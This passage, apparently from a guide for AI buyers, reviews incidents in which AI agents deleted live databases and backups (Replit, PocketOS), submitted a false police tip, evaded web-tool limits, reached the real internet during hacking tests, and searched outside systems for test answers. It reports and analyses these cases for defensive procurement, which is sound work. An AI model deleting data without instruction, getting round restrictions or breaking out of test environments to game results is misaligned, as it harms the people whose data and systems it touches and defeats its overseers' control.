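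The incident revealed that the agent could reach live data from a project still in development, act against an instruction to stop, and misdescribe the platform it was part of. Only the first was a simple matter of configuration, and correcting it would have made the other two much less harmful. Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit then began to separate development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

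Before he started, Lemkin could have checked whether the agent's account had permission to delete live records. He could also have practised a rollback on the first day, when there was little to lose. Neither check requires knowledge of the model. Still, Replit marketed to people who aren't programmers, and they might reasonably expect the vendor to have separated the databases already.

A more serious case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code while working on a routine task, used it to get into the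 live database, and deleted the database and then the backups.

An access key is a password for programs. Whoever put this one in the code probably didn't think they were giving it to the agent. But the agent had permission to read the code, so it could also use the key, which allowed deletion. When the benefits agency lists what its assistant can read, change or contact, it therefore has to include whatever the assistant could do with any passwords and keys it can read.

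Crane blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, and many people online replied that the fault was his. Both sides had some grounds. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could find it, but the agent used that key without being told to, on a task that didn't call for it, and a buyer shouldn't have to treat that as normal. A key that opened the database also shouldn't have given access to the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) misidentifies the agent's supplier, describing Cursor as operated by Anthropic, when the two were separate companies and Anthropic only supplied the model.

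Mallett also reports that the agent produced an apology afterwards. Having an employee watch the agent would not have helped much, because nine seconds is hardly enough time to read what is happening. A rule that a person must approve every deletion would have worked, if the system enforced it outside the model. Searching the code for keys would also have worked, and ordinary security tools can do that in minutes.

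### What Anthropic learned late about its own models

On October 9, 2026, the developer itself reported a batch of surprises. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
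- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

These events happened in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. No customer had deployed the systems involved, so the events don't meet the definition of a failure that surfaced after adoption. They matter to buyers because buyers rent models from the same family, and because the events show how long even a developer with full records can take to notice a failure.

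On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

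Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, after customers had been using the finished version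 for months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet.

Other developers have had similar surprises. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during testing, an agent had used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet and then broken into several outside computers over five days. The agent was apparently looking for the test answers in the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

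These findings don't apply directly to a buyer's own deployment. The models in the hacking tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get, and a system told to invent and perform tasks on random pages is more likely to fill in a stranger's form than one told to summarize a letter. Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. But if the benefits agency's integrator gives the document assistant a web browser to look up doctors' addresses, the assistant could submit a form on a clinic's website in a claimant's name, and the clinic might act on it.

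A contract that requires notice of incidents within 72 hours wouldn't have helped much with the January case, because Anthropic learned of the incident about seven months late. The agency would do better to keep its own record of every website the assistant contacts and everything it sends. Someone who reviewed that record weekly would have noticed a tip to the Philadelphia police within days. A simpler precaution is to let the assistant read web pages but not submit forms.

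METR's role in the discovery was accidental. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to give them to METR. An outside review can reveal facts before the reviewer reads anything, because staff must collect and account for the records.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic found another capability before it sold the model generally. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too powerful to release widely in a secure way. The main concern was its skill at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic limited access to selected organizations under its Project Glasswing programme.

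Organizations in that programme therefore knew about the model's most dangerous capability before they connected it to anything. Anthropic had reason to test for this capability deliberately, because its policy tied releases to tests for severe harms.

Some scepticism about the announcement is reasonable, because "too powerful to release" is also good advertising and outsiders couldn't use the model to check the claim. But Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which makes its warning more believable than ordinary advertising.

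The restriction also provided only a temporary delay. By September, Anthropic's generally available Claude Fable 5.1 let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. The two models may have differed considerably in skill, but a buyer that heard about Mythos Preview in April and thought the subject didn't concern it would have had to reconsider within five months.

The system card for Mythos Preview also contained figures that PocketOS could have used. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic tested how often models acted destructively in its coding tool under "prefill" conditions, in which testers write the start of the model's response and the model continues it. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, and Opus 4.6, a model already on sale, in 40–48%. The tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are far above what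 a customer would see, but they showed that a Claude Opus model would often continue on a destructive course once started on one.

On a different test in the same card, Mythos Preview failed only 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. A reader who saw only that figure would think the problem was nearly solved. When Anthropic monitored actual use, it found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A company that generates a million responses a month could still see up to 100 such cases. Anthropic urged organizations in Project Glasswing not to deploy the model unmonitored, which was probably more useful to them than any of the percentages.

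### Known cases and unknown failure rates

A count of cases like these doesn't show how often AI systems fail, because it leaves out how many systems were in use. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has collected 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker involved. That number would be alarming if companies had run 1,000 agents in that time, but very small if they had run ten million. Cyera also has a reason to look hard for cases, since it sells products for controlling AI agents, though that doesn't make the cases false.

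Whether a failure becomes known depends heavily on its kind. Users notice a missing database within minutes, and an angry founder can publicize the loss on X. The Epic results exist because a university hospital had researchers who could analyse 38,500 stays. Hundreds of other hospitals had the same model and published nothing, and some of them may have had worse results. A wrong income in a benefits summary may never be discovered.

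The sample also makes open developers look worse. Anthropic appears in it several times partly because it searched its records and published what it found. A developer that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, will have no incidents to report. Buyers who rank vendors by the number of known incidents would favor such a developer.

A few of the cases contain real rates, because someone counted the successes as well as the failures. One is the 67% miss rate for sepsis, but it applies to a single hospital, version and threshold.

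For each case, the table gives the channel that would most likely have revealed the problem sooner. These judgments rely on hindsight, which makes the problems look easier to catch than they were. A component record would not have exposed any of these failures, though it would have shown Cursor's customers whose model they were using.

| Case | What surfaced | Who found it, and when | What would probably have caught it earlier |
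|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | It missed 67% of sepsis cases at one hospital | University researchers, about three years after release | The buyer's own silent test, for about two weeks |
| Pieces Technologies | The advertised error rate had no agreed meaning | Texas attorney general; time unclear | Tender questions about how the vendor had measured the rate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Code became less secure when prompts mentioned certain subjects | A security company, ten months after release | Paired tests with and without the buyer's own context |
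| Replit | The agent could delete live data and was wrong about recovery | The customer, nine days into the project | A check of permissions and a practice rollback |
| PocketOS | The agent could use a key it found to delete data and backups | The customer, after the deletion | A search for keys, separate backups and enforced approval of deletions |
| Claude on real websites (developer's own use) | Models submitted a false tip and evaded restrictions | Anthropic; the police heard after 81 days | Regular review of outgoing web traffic by whoever runs the model |
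| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong ability to find security flaws | Anthropic, before general release | The developer's own tests, which did catch it |
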